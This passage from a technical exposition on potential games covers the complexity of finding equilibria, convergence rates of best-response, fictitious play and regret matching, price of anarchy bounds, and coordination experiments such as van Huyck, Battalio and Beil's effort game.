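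The factor 2 comes from a bound on the potential. With linear delays, if no player can cut her cost by more than a factor $q<2$, the potential is at most $2q/(2-q)$ times its minimum, which is close to 2 when $q$ is close to 1. The players in the lower-cost block reach such a profile before their final phase. In that phase, they move only if this cuts their cost by more than a factor of 2. These moves can lower the potential only slightly further, so they hardly affect the players who have already stopped.

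A central planner would have to run these phases, because the players have no reason to wait for their block's turn. The guarantee on the number of moves is also weak in practice, since for linear delays it grows slightly faster than $n^6$, which is a trillion for 100 players.

Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi (2020), in *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games*, reduced the factor to $1.61+\varepsilon$ by letting players respond to modified delays during the algorithm, although Caragiannis and colleagues had suspected that their own factor was close to the best possible. At the new factor, a player may still be able to cut her total delay by about 38%. Results of this kind need the restriction on coefficients, because finding a $\rho$-equilibrium is again PLS-complete if linear delays may have negative constant terms, even though no player ever experiences a negative delay.

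The hard examples also depend on precisely chosen numbers. In smoothed analysis, one adds a little random noise to the costs and asks how long play takes on average. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) proves that, with such noise, better responses reach an exact equilibrium in polynomial expected time in a restricted class of congestion games where finding one is PLS-complete without noise. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) extends this approach to approximate equilibria.

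### The standing of PLS-hardness in 2026

*Compensation Design* (2026) studies payments to agents who each decide whether to take part. It proves that finding a pure equilibrium of one such game is PLS-complete and that the game's better-response paths can be exponentially long. If players may randomise, finding an equilibrium is in CLS, a class inside PLS. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026) proves that this problem is CLS-complete for network congestion games with linear delays.

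A PLS-complete problem is hard only if PLS contains hard problems, which nobody has proved. If P equalled NP, every PLS problem would have a polynomial-time algorithm. AI systems settled several related questions in 2026, but P versus NP was still open in December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). In October, *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* still treated a polynomial-time algorithm for all of PLS as an open possibility.

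One argument for the hardness of PLS lost one of its two assumptions that month. In *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Local Search*, Bitansky and Gerichter (2020) had derived hardness from a cryptographic assumption and the Exponential Time Hypothesis for randomised algorithms, which implies that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) discusses the algorithm that refuted the hypothesis. That algorithm does not provide a fast way to solve PLS. Bitansky and Gerichter also proved PLS hard in an idealised setting where every algorithm can consult the same random function, and that proof does not use the hypothesis.

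The exponentially long improvement paths do not depend on any such assumption. If P equalled NP, a computer could find an equilibrium quickly, but players starting from the same profiles would still need exponentially many improving moves to reach one.

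## Smooth potentials that are not concave

If the potential is not jointly concave, the players' gaps no longer bound how far the potential is from its maximum. The lower bound on the gain from one move still holds, because its proof uses only smoothness in the mover's own strategy. This bound is enough to limit the number of moves.

### A bound of order 1/ε²

Let $M$ again be the largest $L_iD_i^2$, and suppose that some player has a linear gap of at least ε, where $\varepsilon\le M$. By the earlier bound, her best response then raises the potential by at least $\varepsilon^2/(2M)$, and so does a projected step. If such a player moves each time, play stops after at most

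$$\frac{2M\,\big(\max\Phi-\Phi(\text{start})\big)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

moves, with every gap below ε. If each payoff is concave in the player's own strategy, nobody can gain more than her gap, so the final profile is an ε-equilibrium. If not, a long jump may still gain a lot.

The 1/ε² bound is for players who know only the slopes of their payoffs. If players can calculate their best gains, the earlier bound of $(\max\Phi-\Phi(\text{start}))/\varepsilon$ moves applies and is better.

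The final profile need not be close to a maximum of the potential. Suppose two partners choose efforts between 0 and 1 and both receive

$$\Phi(x_1,x_2)=3x_1x_2-x_1^2-x_2^2.$$

This potential is concave in each partner's own effort, but along the diagonal $x_1=x_2$ it equals $x_1^2$, which curves upwards. The maximum is 1, at $(1,1)$, and $(0,0)$ is an equilibrium with a potential of 0. Here $L_i=2$, $D_i=1$ and $M=2$. With ε = 0.1 and a start at $(0.1,\,0)$, the bound is 404 moves. If partner 2 moves first, seven alternating best responses are enough to reach $(1,1)$. If play starts at $(0.03,\,0)$, both gaps are already below 0.1, so nobody moves and the potential stays just below zero.

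### Mixed strategies in finite games

The most important potentials without concavity come from finite games in which players may randomise. In the mixed extension of a finite game, player $i$ chooses a probability $x_i(a_i)$ for each of her strategies $a_i$, the players draw their strategies independently, and payoffs are expected values. If the finite game has an exact potential, so does its mixed extension, namely the expected potential

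$$\Phi(x)=\sum_a\Phi(a)\prod_i x_i(a_i).$$

Take the two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge. The potential was 0 if both yield, 1 if one pushes on and −1 if both do. If they push on with probabilities $p$ and $q$, it becomes

$$\Phi(p,q)=p+q-3pq.$$

The expected potential is linear in each player's own probabilities, so $L_i=0$ and a best response raises the potential by exactly the mover's gap. The bound of order 1/ε² does not apply because it assumed $\varepsilon\le M$ and $M$ is now zero, but each best response by a player with a gap of at least ε raises the potential by at least ε. At least one of a player's best responses is always a pure strategy, which is a strategy played with certainty. If players choose pure best responses, play becomes an ordinary improvement path in the finite game once everybody has moved. Mixing matters when players adjust gradually or simultaneously, or when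 we want to study a mixed equilibrium itself.

Linearity in each player's own strategy does not make the potential concave in all of them. In fact, the expected potential is jointly concave only if the players' contributions to it simply add up:

$$\Phi(a)=\sum_i\varphi_i(a_i).$$

To prove this, pick two players, let each mix between two strategies, and fix a pure strategy for everyone else. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the second strategy, the potential has the form $A+Bp+Cq+Dpq$, where

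$$D=\Phi(y_i,y_j)-\Phi(x_i,y_j)-\Phi(y_i,x_j)+\Phi(x_i,x_j).$$

Along the line $p=q$ the second derivative is $2D$, and along the line $p=1-q$ it is $-2D$. Concavity requires that neither be positive, so $D=0$. Player $i$'s switch from $x_i$ to $y_i$ therefore changes the potential by the same amount whichever strategy $j$ uses. This holds for every pair, so we can change the other players' strategies one at a time without affecting how much $i$'s switch changes the potential. If we move from a fixed profile to $a$ one player at a time, each player adds an amount that depends only on her own strategy, which gives the sum above.

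With a potential of this form, each player has a best strategy regardless of what the others do, so there is no strategic interaction. Even the prisoner's dilemma fails the test, since its potential gives $D=4-3-3+0=-2$. The game's only equilibrium maximises the potential, but this does not follow from the concave theory.

An equilibrium in which every player gives every strategy a positive probability is usually a saddle of the potential. All the slopes are zero there, and so is the second derivative with respect to each single probability. The curvatures in the different directions therefore sum to zero, so unless they all vanish, the potential rises in some directions and falls in others. The drivers have such an equilibrium at $p=q=\tfrac13$. If they change these probabilities by $s$ and $u$, the potential becomes $\tfrac13-3su$, so it rises when one driver becomes bolder and the other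 more cautious. The potential is 1 at the two pure equilibria, where exactly one driver pushes on.

### Pure equilibria from almost every start

Since mixed equilibria are usually saddles, one would expect play to drift away from them. Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017), in *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games*, prove this for players who move continuously towards their current best responses $b(x)$:

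$$\frac{dx}{dt}=b(x)-x.$$

This can describe a large population in which a small fraction of people reconsider at each moment. In almost every finite game with an exact or weighted potential, and from almost every start, these dynamics have a unique path, which leads to a pure equilibrium $x^*$ with

$$\|x(t)-x^*\|\le c\,e^{-t}.$$

In almost every potential game, each player strictly loses by leaving a pure equilibrium $x^*$, so $x^*$ is the unique best response to all nearby profiles. Once play is close enough to $x^*$, every player moves straight toward it and the remaining distance shrinks like $e^{-t}$, which gives the convergence rate.

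The harder part is to show that paths rarely end at a mixed equilibrium. Near an equilibrium where every player mixes over all strategies, at a small distance $d$, the potential differs from its equilibrium value by at most a multiple of $d^2$, but it rises at a rate of at least a multiple of $d$. A path that converges to the equilibrium can therefore spend only a time proportional to $d$ at distances between $d/2$ and $d$. Summing these times over repeated halvings of $d$ gives a finite total, so the path reaches the equilibrium in finite time. But the dynamics shrink volumes only at a steady exponential rate, so they cannot shrink a region of positive volume to a point in finite time. The set of starting points that lead to the equilibrium therefore has zero volume. If some players use only some of their strategies at the equilibrium, the proof first projects play onto a smaller game in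 which everyone mixes over all strategies.

### What "almost every" leaves out

A set of starting points can have zero volume and still contain the natural ones. At the bridge, a driver gains by pushing on if the other does so with probability below ⅓, and by yielding if the probability is above ⅓. If $p>q$ at the start, the first driver ends up pushing on and the second yielding, and if $p<q$ the roles are reversed. Only starts on the diagonal $p=q$, which has zero area, lead to the mixed equilibrium, but two drivers with the same habits start there. If both start by yielding, their probabilities of pushing on rise at the same rate and reach $p=q=\tfrac13$ at time $\ln1.5$, or about 0.41. At that point every strategy is a best response, so the drivers may stay there for any length of time and then leave for either pure equilibrium.

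The theorem is also limited to regular games, a notion due to John Harsanyi. In a potential game, an equilibrium is regular if every strategy that a player leaves unused is strictly worse than those she uses, and if the matrix of second derivatives of $\Phi$ in the probabilities that players can still vary is invertible. A game is regular if all its equilibria are. Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017) prove in *Regular Potential Games* that games that are not regular have zero volume among weighted potential games, among exact potential games and among games with identical payoffs. They need a separate result for each class because each later class has zero volume within the one before. Regular games have a finite, odd number of equilibria, and the bridge game has three.

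Games written with round numbers also form a set of zero volume, so the theorem does not guarantee that they are regular. In the earlier example with a narrow and a wide road, suppose the wide road takes 30 minutes instead of 25. If all three drivers take the narrow road, each also spends 30 minutes. This equilibrium is not regular, because the unused road is just as good.

The constant $c$ depends on the game and the starting point, and Swenson and colleagues point out that it can be arbitrarily large in games close to irregular ones. Suppose player 2 always gains by switching from A to B, but player 1 gains by switching only if player 2 chooses B with a probability above 0.999. If both start at A, player 1 stays there until time $\ln1{,}000$, or about 6.9, so $c$ has to be 1,000.

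A large constant costs far more when time runs in rounds. In fictitious play, a new choice after $t$ rounds moves the average that players respond to by only about $1/t$ of the way. So $t$ rounds correspond to about $\ln t$ units of continuous time, and a delay that looks modest on the continuous clock becomes exponentially long. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, construct games in which this happens. Both players receive the same payoff, which for four strategies each is

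$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&3\\0&6&7&0\\0&5&0&4\\1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

From the bottom left corner, players who take turns making best responses follow the numbers inwards and reach 7, the only equilibrium, in six moves. Fictitious play visits the same entries but waits at each one. Suppose the next mover's current strategy has a total past payoff of $R$ and now earns $k$ per round. Her next strategy on the spiral earns $k+1$ but starts from a total of zero, so it needs about $R$ rounds to catch up, and by then its own total is about $(k+1)R$. The waits therefore multiply. With $n$ strategies each, the number of rounds grows at least in proportion to

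$$4^n\big((n/2-2)!\big)^4,$$

which is about $3\times10^{30}$ for $n=20$, where alternating best responses need 38 moves. On the continuous clock, $3\times10^{30}$ rounds correspond to only about 70 units of time.

### Regret matching

Regret matching is another rule based on past payoffs, and its variants helped computers beat the best human poker players. For each strategy, a player keeps a running total of how much more or less it would have earned in each round than the mixture she used. In the next round she plays each strategy with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. The variant RM⁺ differs only in resetting negative totals to zero after every round. Neither rule needs a step length.

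Whether regret matching reaches equilibria in potential games had been an open question for two decades. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, give opposite answers for the two versions when it comes to speed. Suppose payoffs lie within a range of 1, each player has at most $m$ strategies, and $R_\Phi$ is the range of the potential. If players take turns using RM⁺ and skip their turn when they could gain at most ε, they reach an ε-equilibrium within

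$$1+\frac{(mR_\Phi)^2}{\varepsilon^4}$$

rounds.

The proof again adds up guaranteed gains. If a player's best possible gain is $g$ and her totals add up to $S$ after the update, her new mixture earns at least $g^2/S$ more than the old one against the same opponents. After $t$ rounds, $S\le m\sqrt t$. So if some player can gain more than ε in each of $T$ rounds, each round raises the potential by at least $\varepsilon^2/(m\sqrt T)$, and together they raise it by at least $\varepsilon^2\sqrt T/m$. The total increase cannot exceed $R_\Phi$.

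Smaller totals would mean larger gains, so it helps to forget. If players multiply their totals by $1-\gamma$ after every round, the bound becomes

$$1+\frac{mR_\Phi}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt\gamma}.$$

With ten strategies, $R_\Phi=1$ and ε = 0.1, the first bound is about a million rounds. If players keep three quarters of their totals each round, the second bound is about 2,000 rounds. A sequence of best responses that each gain more than 0.1 would end in fewer than ten moves, so regret matching is not the fastest way to reach an equilibrium in a finite potential game. Its advantages are that it also works in other kinds of games and needs no tuning.

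Anagnostides and colleagues adapt the spiral game to show that plain regret matching may need $m^{\Omega(m)}$ rounds, meaning at least $m$ to a power proportional to $m$, to reach a $1/(2m)$-equilibrium with two players. This holds whether the players move in turn or simultaneously, and a similar bound holds if they start by choosing all strategies with equal probability. While play is stuck at one entry, the strategies further along the spiral build up very negative totals. A total can rise by at most 1 per round, so a player ignores a strategy with a total of −1,000 for at least 1,000 rounds. RM⁺ avoids this delay by resetting negative totals to zero.

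In the same games, the record of play under plain regret matching comes within ε of the set of coarse correlated equilibria after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, but the players' current strategies need a number of rounds exponential in $1/\varepsilon$ to reach an ε-equilibrium. Small regret therefore does not imply that the players are close to a Nash equilibrium, even in a potential game.

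RM⁺ also works for smooth functions that are not linear in each player's probabilities, though a player may then overshoot when her totals are small. The sum of her squared totals grows by at least the square of her gap each round, so her steps eventually become short enough to avoid overshooting. Play reaches a profile with small gaps, with a bound of order $1/\varepsilon^4$ if the totals start high enough and $1/\varepsilon^8$ if they start at zero. It is unknown whether plain regret matching always converges in potential games when players take turns.

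### The cost of exact solutions

All these bounds are polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, which is good enough for ε = 0.01 but not for an exact equilibrium. Under a 1/ε² bound, each further decimal place of accuracy multiplies the number of moves by 100, whereas under strong concavity it only adds a fixed number. Complexity theory gives reason to doubt that any algorithm can avoid such growth in general.

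The relevant class is CLS (continuous local search), which Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 2011. It is defined by a problem with two continuous functions on a cube. One assigns a value to each point, and the other maps each point to a next point. The task is to find a point where moving to the next point improves the value by no more than a given tolerance, which may be exponentially small. A problem belongs to CLS if it reduces to this one in polynomial time.

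Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, prove that CLS contains exactly the problems in both PLS and another class, PPAD. The basic PPAD problem concerns a network of one-way paths that is too large to list. Given the start of one path, one must find any other place where a path starts or ends. Finding an equilibrium of a general finite game is as hard as any problem in PPAD. With a fast algorithm for CLS, we could solve at least one of any pair of problems, one from PLS and one from PPAD, though we could not choose which.

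The same paper proves that finding a point where gradient descent stops is CLS-complete, even for a smooth function on a square. The construction represents the paths of a PPAD problem as channels in the function's landscape. Where two channels meet, the landscape must have a flat spot that does not solve the PPAD problem. The construction hides this spot in a labyrinth, so that finding it would solve a PLS problem.

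For the mixed extension of a potential game, the points where gradient steps stop are the equilibria, pure and mixed. Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete, and one might hope that allowing mixed ones makes the search easy. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, prove that it is still CLS-complete. They turn a smooth function $\varphi$ into a game in which two teams choose points $x$ and $y$ and share, in simplified form, the payoff

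$$-\|x-y\|^2+\varepsilon\varphi(x).$$

Without the first term, a team could mix over distant points, and its mixture would not correspond to any one solution. Imitation keeps both teams close together. If $\varphi$ slopes upwards where they are, a short step gains in proportion to its length and loses only in proportion to the square of its length, so the teams can be in equilibrium only where gradient steps stop. The full construction replaces each team with many players who each choose one binary digit, and adds other players who calculate $\varphi$.

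The payoffs in that construction depend on groups of five players. In September 2026, *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* extended the result to games in which players interact only in pairs and have two strategies each, and from these to road networks where each delay is proportional to the number of users. The original hard problem contains squares such as $z^2$, but an expected potential is linear in each player's probability, so the proof replaces $z$ with two copies and $z^2$ with their product. Because the copies might differ, the proof also adds control players. If any control player mixes in equilibrium, the copies she controls must be equal and give a solution. If none mixes, their pure choices solve a discrete search problem that also yields a solution.

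These hardness results are compatible with the polynomial bounds because they concern exponentially small tolerances. A tolerance of $\varepsilon = 2^{-100}$ takes only about 100 binary digits to write down, but $1/\varepsilon^2$ is about $10^{60}$. Babichenko and Rubinstein note that a tolerance of one over a polynomial in the size of the problem is easy to reach because the potential is bounded. Fearnley and colleagues add that minimising a convex function, which corresponds to maximising a concave potential, is possible in polynomial time even to exponential precision. The exponential rate of best-response dynamics is also compatible with the hardness results, since nothing bounds the constant $c$ in terms of the size of the game.

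A small ε also does not guarantee that an exact equilibrium is nearby. According to *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, in some three-player potential games ε must be doubly exponentially small, on the order of $1/2^{2^n}$, before every ε-equilibrium is close to an exact one. Writing such a tolerance in binary would take exponentially many digits.

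## What the equilibrium is worth to the players

Improving moves raise the potential, but they can leave the players worse off than when they started. In the prisoner's dilemma, the potential is highest where both suspects get 1, even though both could get 6. In the Cournot market, the three firms earn 27 in total at the equilibrium $(3,3,3)$, where the potential reaches its maximum. They would earn 36 if they formed a cartel and made 2 units each.

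If the firms start at the cartel's output, firm 1's best response is to make 4 units. This raises its profit from 12 to 16 and the potential from 48 to 52. But the price falls by 2, so the other two firms lose 4 each, and total profit falls from 36 to 32. The change in the potential equals firm 1's gain and doesn't include the others' combined loss of 8.

### What the firms are maximising

Monderer and Shapley (1996) asked what the firms in a Cournot market jointly maximise, but had no answer. Economists had already taken up the question, including Bergstrom and Varian in *Two Remarks on Cournot Equilibria* and Slade (1994) in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*. Slade starts with the two extremes of a monopolist, which maximises profit, and a competitive industry, whose selfish firms act as if they were jointly maximising social welfare. She then derives conditions under which a few firms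 sharing a market also act as if they were jointly maximising a single function, which she calls "fictitious".

For linear demand, we can write this function in terms of the two extremes. Total profit is $12Q-Q^2$. Buyers gain $Q^2/2$, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. Total surplus, which is profit plus the buyers' gain, is therefore $12Q-Q^2/2$. With $n$ firms, the potential equals

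$$\frac1n\big(12Q-Q^2\big)+\frac{n-1}{n}\Big(12Q-\frac{Q^2}{2}\Big)-\frac12\sum_i\Big(q_i-\frac Qn\Big)^2.$$

The first two terms are a weighted average of profit and total surplus. With one firm, the potential is profit, and as the number of firms grows, almost all the weight shifts to total surplus. The last term penalizes unequal outputs. Nobody in the market has a reason to care about this penalty, since neither total profit nor the buyers' gain depends on how the firms divide the output. At $(3,3,3)$ the penalty is zero, so the potential is a third of 27 plus two thirds of 67.5, which is 54.

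The firms therefore earn less at the equilibrium than they would as a cartel, but total surplus is higher, at 67.5 out of a possible 72 compared with 54 under the cartel. *Efficiency Loss in a Cournot Oligopoly with Convex Market Demand* (2012) compares equilibrium and collusion with the optimum for convex demand curves, where the game generally has no exact potential.

Colluding firms also play a potential game, as *A Gibbsian approach to potential game theory* points out, with total profit as the potential. Both potentials have the form

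$$12Q-\sum_iq_i^2-\kappa\sum_{i<j}q_iq_j,$$

with $\kappa=1$ for competing firms and $\kappa=2$ for colluding ones. The extra weight on the products is the revenue that each firm's output takes from the others.

### When the potential is close to the total cost

If the potential never differs much from the players' total cost, minimising one nearly minimises the other. Suppose every delay in a congestion game is linear, $c_e(k)=a_ek+b_e$ with nonnegative coefficients. A resource with $k$ users adds $a_ek^2+b_ek$ to the total cost $C$ and $a_ek(k+1)/2+b_ek$ to Rosenthal's potential. Hence

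$$\tfrac12C(x)\le\Phi(x)\le C(x).$$

Let $\hat x$ minimise the potential and let $x^*$ minimise the total cost. Then

$$C(\hat x)\le2\Phi(\hat x)\le2\Phi(x^*)\le2C(x^*).$$

Since $\hat x$ is an equilibrium, some equilibrium has a total delay at most twice the optimum. For polynomial delays of degree $d$ with nonnegative coefficients, the same argument gives a factor of $d+1$.

The three drivers who choose between a narrow and a wide road lose much less than this. In equilibrium, two take the narrow road and one takes the wide road, for a total of 65 minutes. The lowest total is 60 minutes, with only one driver on the narrow road. That arrangement is not an equilibrium, because a second driver can save 5 minutes by switching to the narrow road, though this makes the first driver's trip 10 minutes longer.

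When players share a fixed cost, the potential is higher than the total cost. If $k$ users of a link each pay $1/k$ of its price, the link adds its price times $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k$ to the potential. With $n$ players, some equilibrium therefore costs at most $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$ times the optimum, a factor of about 5.2 for 100 players.

Even the best equilibrium in such games can cost more than necessary. Suppose three players can split the cost of a 1.1 link equally, or use private links that cost 1, 1/2 and 1/3 respectively. If all three share, each pays about 0.37, so the third player switches to her private link. The other two now pay 0.55 each, so the second switches as well. The first would then pay the full 1.1, so she also switches. The only equilibrium therefore costs about 1.83 in total, while sharing would cost 1.1.

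### The worst equilibrium

The bounds above concern the best equilibrium. The ratio of its total cost to the optimum is called the price of stability, and the same ratio for the worst equilibrium is called the price of anarchy. Improving moves can stop at any equilibrium, so we need a bound on the price of anarchy to guarantee a limit on the total cost wherever play ends up.

For linear delays, the total delay in the worst equilibrium can be 2.5 times the optimum. In one example, there are three players and six resources, $g_1,g_2,g_3$ and $h_1,h_2,h_3$, each with a delay equal to its number of users. Player $i$ can use her own pair, $g_i$ and $h_i$, or the next player's $g$ together with both of the other players' $h$. If all three use their own pairs, each has a delay of 2. If all three choose the other option, each $h$ has two users and each $g$ has one, so each player's delay is 2 + 2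 + 1 = 5. A player who switched back to her own pair would be the third user of her $h$ and the second user of her $g$, so her delay would still be 5. This is therefore an equilibrium, and its total delay is 15, compared with 6 when all three use their own pairs.

No equilibrium can do worse than this. At an equilibrium $x$, no player would pay less by switching to her strategy in the optimum $x^*$. If we add up what each player would pay after such a switch, we get at most

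$$\sum_e n_e(x^*)\,c_e\big(n_e(x)+1\big)\le\tfrac53C(x^*)+\tfrac13C(x).$$

The second step uses the inequality $y(z+1)\le\tfrac53y^2+\tfrac13z^2$, which holds for all nonnegative integers $y$ and $z$. Since no player can lower their cost by switching, $C(x)\le\tfrac53C(x^*)+\tfrac13C(x)$, and therefore $C(x)\le2.5\,C(x^*)$. This argument does not use the potential.

Tim Roughgarden made the method general, and he called the games it covers smooth. The name is unfortunate here, because it has nothing to do with gradients, as Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, point out in a footnote. In their definition, a game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if some profile $x^*$ with the highest total payoff satisfies

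$$\sum_iu_i(x_i^*,x_{-i})\ge\lambda\,U(x^*)-\mu\,U(x)\qquad\text{for every profile }x,$$

where $U$ is the sum of the payoffs, $\lambda>0$ and $\mu>-1$. At an equilibrium, the left side is at most $U(x)$, so every equilibrium achieves at least a fraction $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ of the optimum.

The bound extends to coarse correlated equilibria because each player's deviation in the proof is the fixed strategy $x_i^*$, which she can choose before she hears any recommendation. Anagnostides and Sandholm also found that if $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ approaches 1 fast enough as the number of players grows, certain simple learning rules reach profiles where almost every player is close to a best response.

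A game can have bad equilibria even when its potential is proportional to the players' total payoff. Suppose four guests sit in a circle, each dislikes both neighbours, and each chooses one of two rooms. A guest's payoff is the number of disliked guests in the other room. The potential is half the total payoff, so its maximum is also the best outcome. In that outcome, opposite guests share a room and each guest receives 2. But if guests 1 and 2 take one room and guests 3 and 4 the other, each receives 1 and would still receive 1 after switching. The price of stability is therefore 1 and the price of anarchy is 2.

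*Assignment Games with Conflicts* (Anshelevich, Postl and Wexler, 2018) shows that Roughgarden's inequality cannot give a guarantee better than one third of the optimum for games of this kind. The paper gets the correct value of one half by letting each player deviate to a room chosen by coin toss instead of to $x_i^*$. A guest who tosses a coin expects half of the guests they dislike to be in the other room, whatever the others do.

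### Good outcomes before equilibrium

Chien and Sinclair's bound on the number of moves to an approximate equilibrium requires symmetric players. Without symmetry, reaching one can take exponentially many moves. Awerbuch, Azar and colleagues, in *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games*, show that the total cost can fall nearly to the price-of-anarchy bound long before the players reach an approximate equilibrium.

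Players again move only if they can cut their own cost by more than a fraction ε. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the sum of the most that each player could save by moving alone. The result needs two conditions, which Awerbuch and colleagues call being $\beta$-nice:

$$C(x)\le\beta\,C(x^*)+2\Delta(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Phi(x)\le C(x).$$

Under the first condition, players at a high-cost profile can always save a lot by deviating individually. The condition holds with $\beta=2.5$ when delays are linear, because the inequality used for the price of anarchy gives $C(x)-\Delta(x)\le\tfrac53C(x^*)+\tfrac13C(x)$ at any profile, so $C(x)\le2.5\,C(x^*)+1.5\,\Delta(x)$.

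Suppose that, among the players who can cut their cost by more than ε, the one with the largest absolute saving always moves. Fix a small $\delta$. If these players could together save more than $\delta C(x)$, the mover saves more than $\delta C(x)/n$, which is at least $\delta\Phi(x)/n$. The potential therefore falls by at least a fraction $\delta/n$, which can happen at most

$$\frac n\delta\ln\frac{\Phi(\text{start})}{\min\Phi}$$

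times. So within that many moves, play reaches a profile where these players could together save at most $\delta C(x)$. The others could save at most $\varepsilon C(x)$, and the first condition then gives

$$C(x)\le\frac{\beta}{1-2(\varepsilon+\delta)}\,C(x^*).$$

With 100 players, linear delays, ε = δ = 0.01 and a starting potential 100 times its minimum, about 46,000 moves are enough to bring the total cost to at most 2.61 times the optimum.

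The players can also move in any order, as long as everyone gets a chance in every $T$ steps. In congestion games, this version needs delays that never fall with more users and satisfy the earlier bounded-jump condition with constant α. It also requires $\delta\ge4\varepsilon$. The number of steps is then at most proportional to

$$\frac{\alpha n}{\varepsilon\delta}\,T\,\ln\frac{\Phi(\text{start})}{\min\Phi}.$$

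Awerbuch and colleagues write α for the threshold and γ for the jump. The proof works like Chien and Sinclair's for arbitrary orders, but it follows the player who can reduce their cost the most instead of the one with the highest cost.

The total cost can rise again later, since only the potential has to fall with each improving move. With linear delays, the total cost can at most double, because it is never less than the potential and never more than twice the potential.

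The threshold is essential. Awerbuch and colleagues construct a congestion game with linear delays in which players who take every gain, however small, can still have a total delay of order $\sqrt n/\log n$ times the optimum after exponentially many best responses. Some of the players act as the digits of a binary counter that counts down. Each of them could cut her delay by a factor of $\sqrt n$ by switching to another resource if it were empty, but $\sqrt n$ other players move onto that resource just before each of her turns, so she never switches.

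The guaranteed ratio is about 2.62 for weighted players, whose effect on a linear delay depends on their size. It is 2 for the guests and their two rooms, if the guests choose best responses. With polynomial delays of degree $d$, it is roughly $d^d$, which is a weak guarantee even for cubic delays. Anshelevich and colleagues later proved convergence results for potential games without the bounded-jump condition, using a more general form of niceness that is a weaker version of Roughgarden's smoothness.

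### Which equilibrium people play

If a game has several equilibria, the one that maximises the potential is a natural candidate for a prediction. But it can't be a prediction that people find the outcome they like best. Milchtaich (2023), in *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games*, gives two games with the same potential:

| | First game: Left | First game: Right | Second game: Left | Second game: Right | Potential: Left | Potential: Right |
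|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | −3, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The potential is highest at the top left in both games. In the first game, this is the better equilibrium for both players, and in the second it is the worse one.

The top left differs from the bottom right in how play responds to a mistake. If one player leaves the bottom right by accident, she gains 1 by going back, while the other player gains 3 by following her. If she leaves the top left, she gains 3 by going back, and the other player gains 1 by following. In two-player games like these, the rule picks the same equilibrium as risk dominance, an older criterion that compares how much players lose by deviating from each equilibrium. Logit response, where players make occasional mistakes, also favours the potential's maximum in the long run, but experiments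 rarely last long enough for that result to apply.

The best-known evidence comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort $e_i$ from 1 to 7, and each student earned, in dollars,

$$0.2\min(e_1,\dots,e_n)-0.1\,e_i+0.6.$$

Everyone choosing the same effort is an equilibrium, whatever the level. At level 7 each student earns \$1.30, and at level 1 each earns \$0.70. The potential is $0.2\min(e)-0.1\sum e_i$, which equals $(0.2-0.1n)e$ when everyone chooses $e$. With 14 or more players it is highest at level 1. In a variant where effort was free, it is highest at level 7. With two players it is the same at every level, so it gives no prediction. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports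 these outcomes:

| Treatment | Maximum of the potential | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Large group, costly effort** | Level 1 | 72% reached level 1 within ten rounds |
| **Large group, free effort** | Level 7 | 96% reached level 7 by the fifth round |
| **Large group, costly effort again** | Level 1 | 84% reached level 1 within five rounds |
| **Pairs, new partner each round** | Any common level | No clear trend |
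| **Pairs, same partner throughout** | Any common level | 90% reached level 7 within seven rounds |

Monderer and Shapley noticed that the large groups had moved to the potential's maximum both when effort was costly and when it was free. They cautioned that this might be a coincidence.

There are good reasons for that caution. When effort is free, choosing 7 never earns a student less than choosing a lower level, so the potential isn't needed to predict that choice. When effort is costly, a single student who chooses low effort makes high effort a waste for everyone else. Crawford explains the results by how players learn from earlier rounds. In a simplified version with two effort levels, one low choice makes low effort the better option for everyone if the whole group plays together. If players are paired at random, low effort becomes the better option only when more than half of the population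 chooses it.

In a related experiment, earnings depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum. Groups settled on the equilibrium given by their first median, which varied considerably between groups. This result is harder to reconcile with any rule that picks one equilibrium from the payoffs alone.

Goeree and Holt (2005) designed a sharper test in *An experimental study of costly coordination*. If each of $n$ players earns the minimum effort minus $c$ times their own, the potential is highest at the top effort when $nc<1$ and at the bottom when $nc>1$. In the original large groups, the comparable value of $nc$ was 0 or at least 7, which Goeree and Holt consider extreme. They used pairs with $c=1/4$ or $c=3/4$, so $nc$ was 0.5 or 1.5. Changing $c$ between these values changes neither the set of equilibria nor the best response to any effort by the partner. A theory in which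 players only respond to the previous round therefore predicts the same behavior at both costs.

Sixty students in six sessions chose efforts between 110 and 170 for ten rounds, with random partners. Efforts in both treatments started near the middle of the range, but by the fifth round they were clearly higher in the treatment where effort cost less. This result is better evidence for the potential than the original match, though it also supports other theories in which the cost of mistakes matters.

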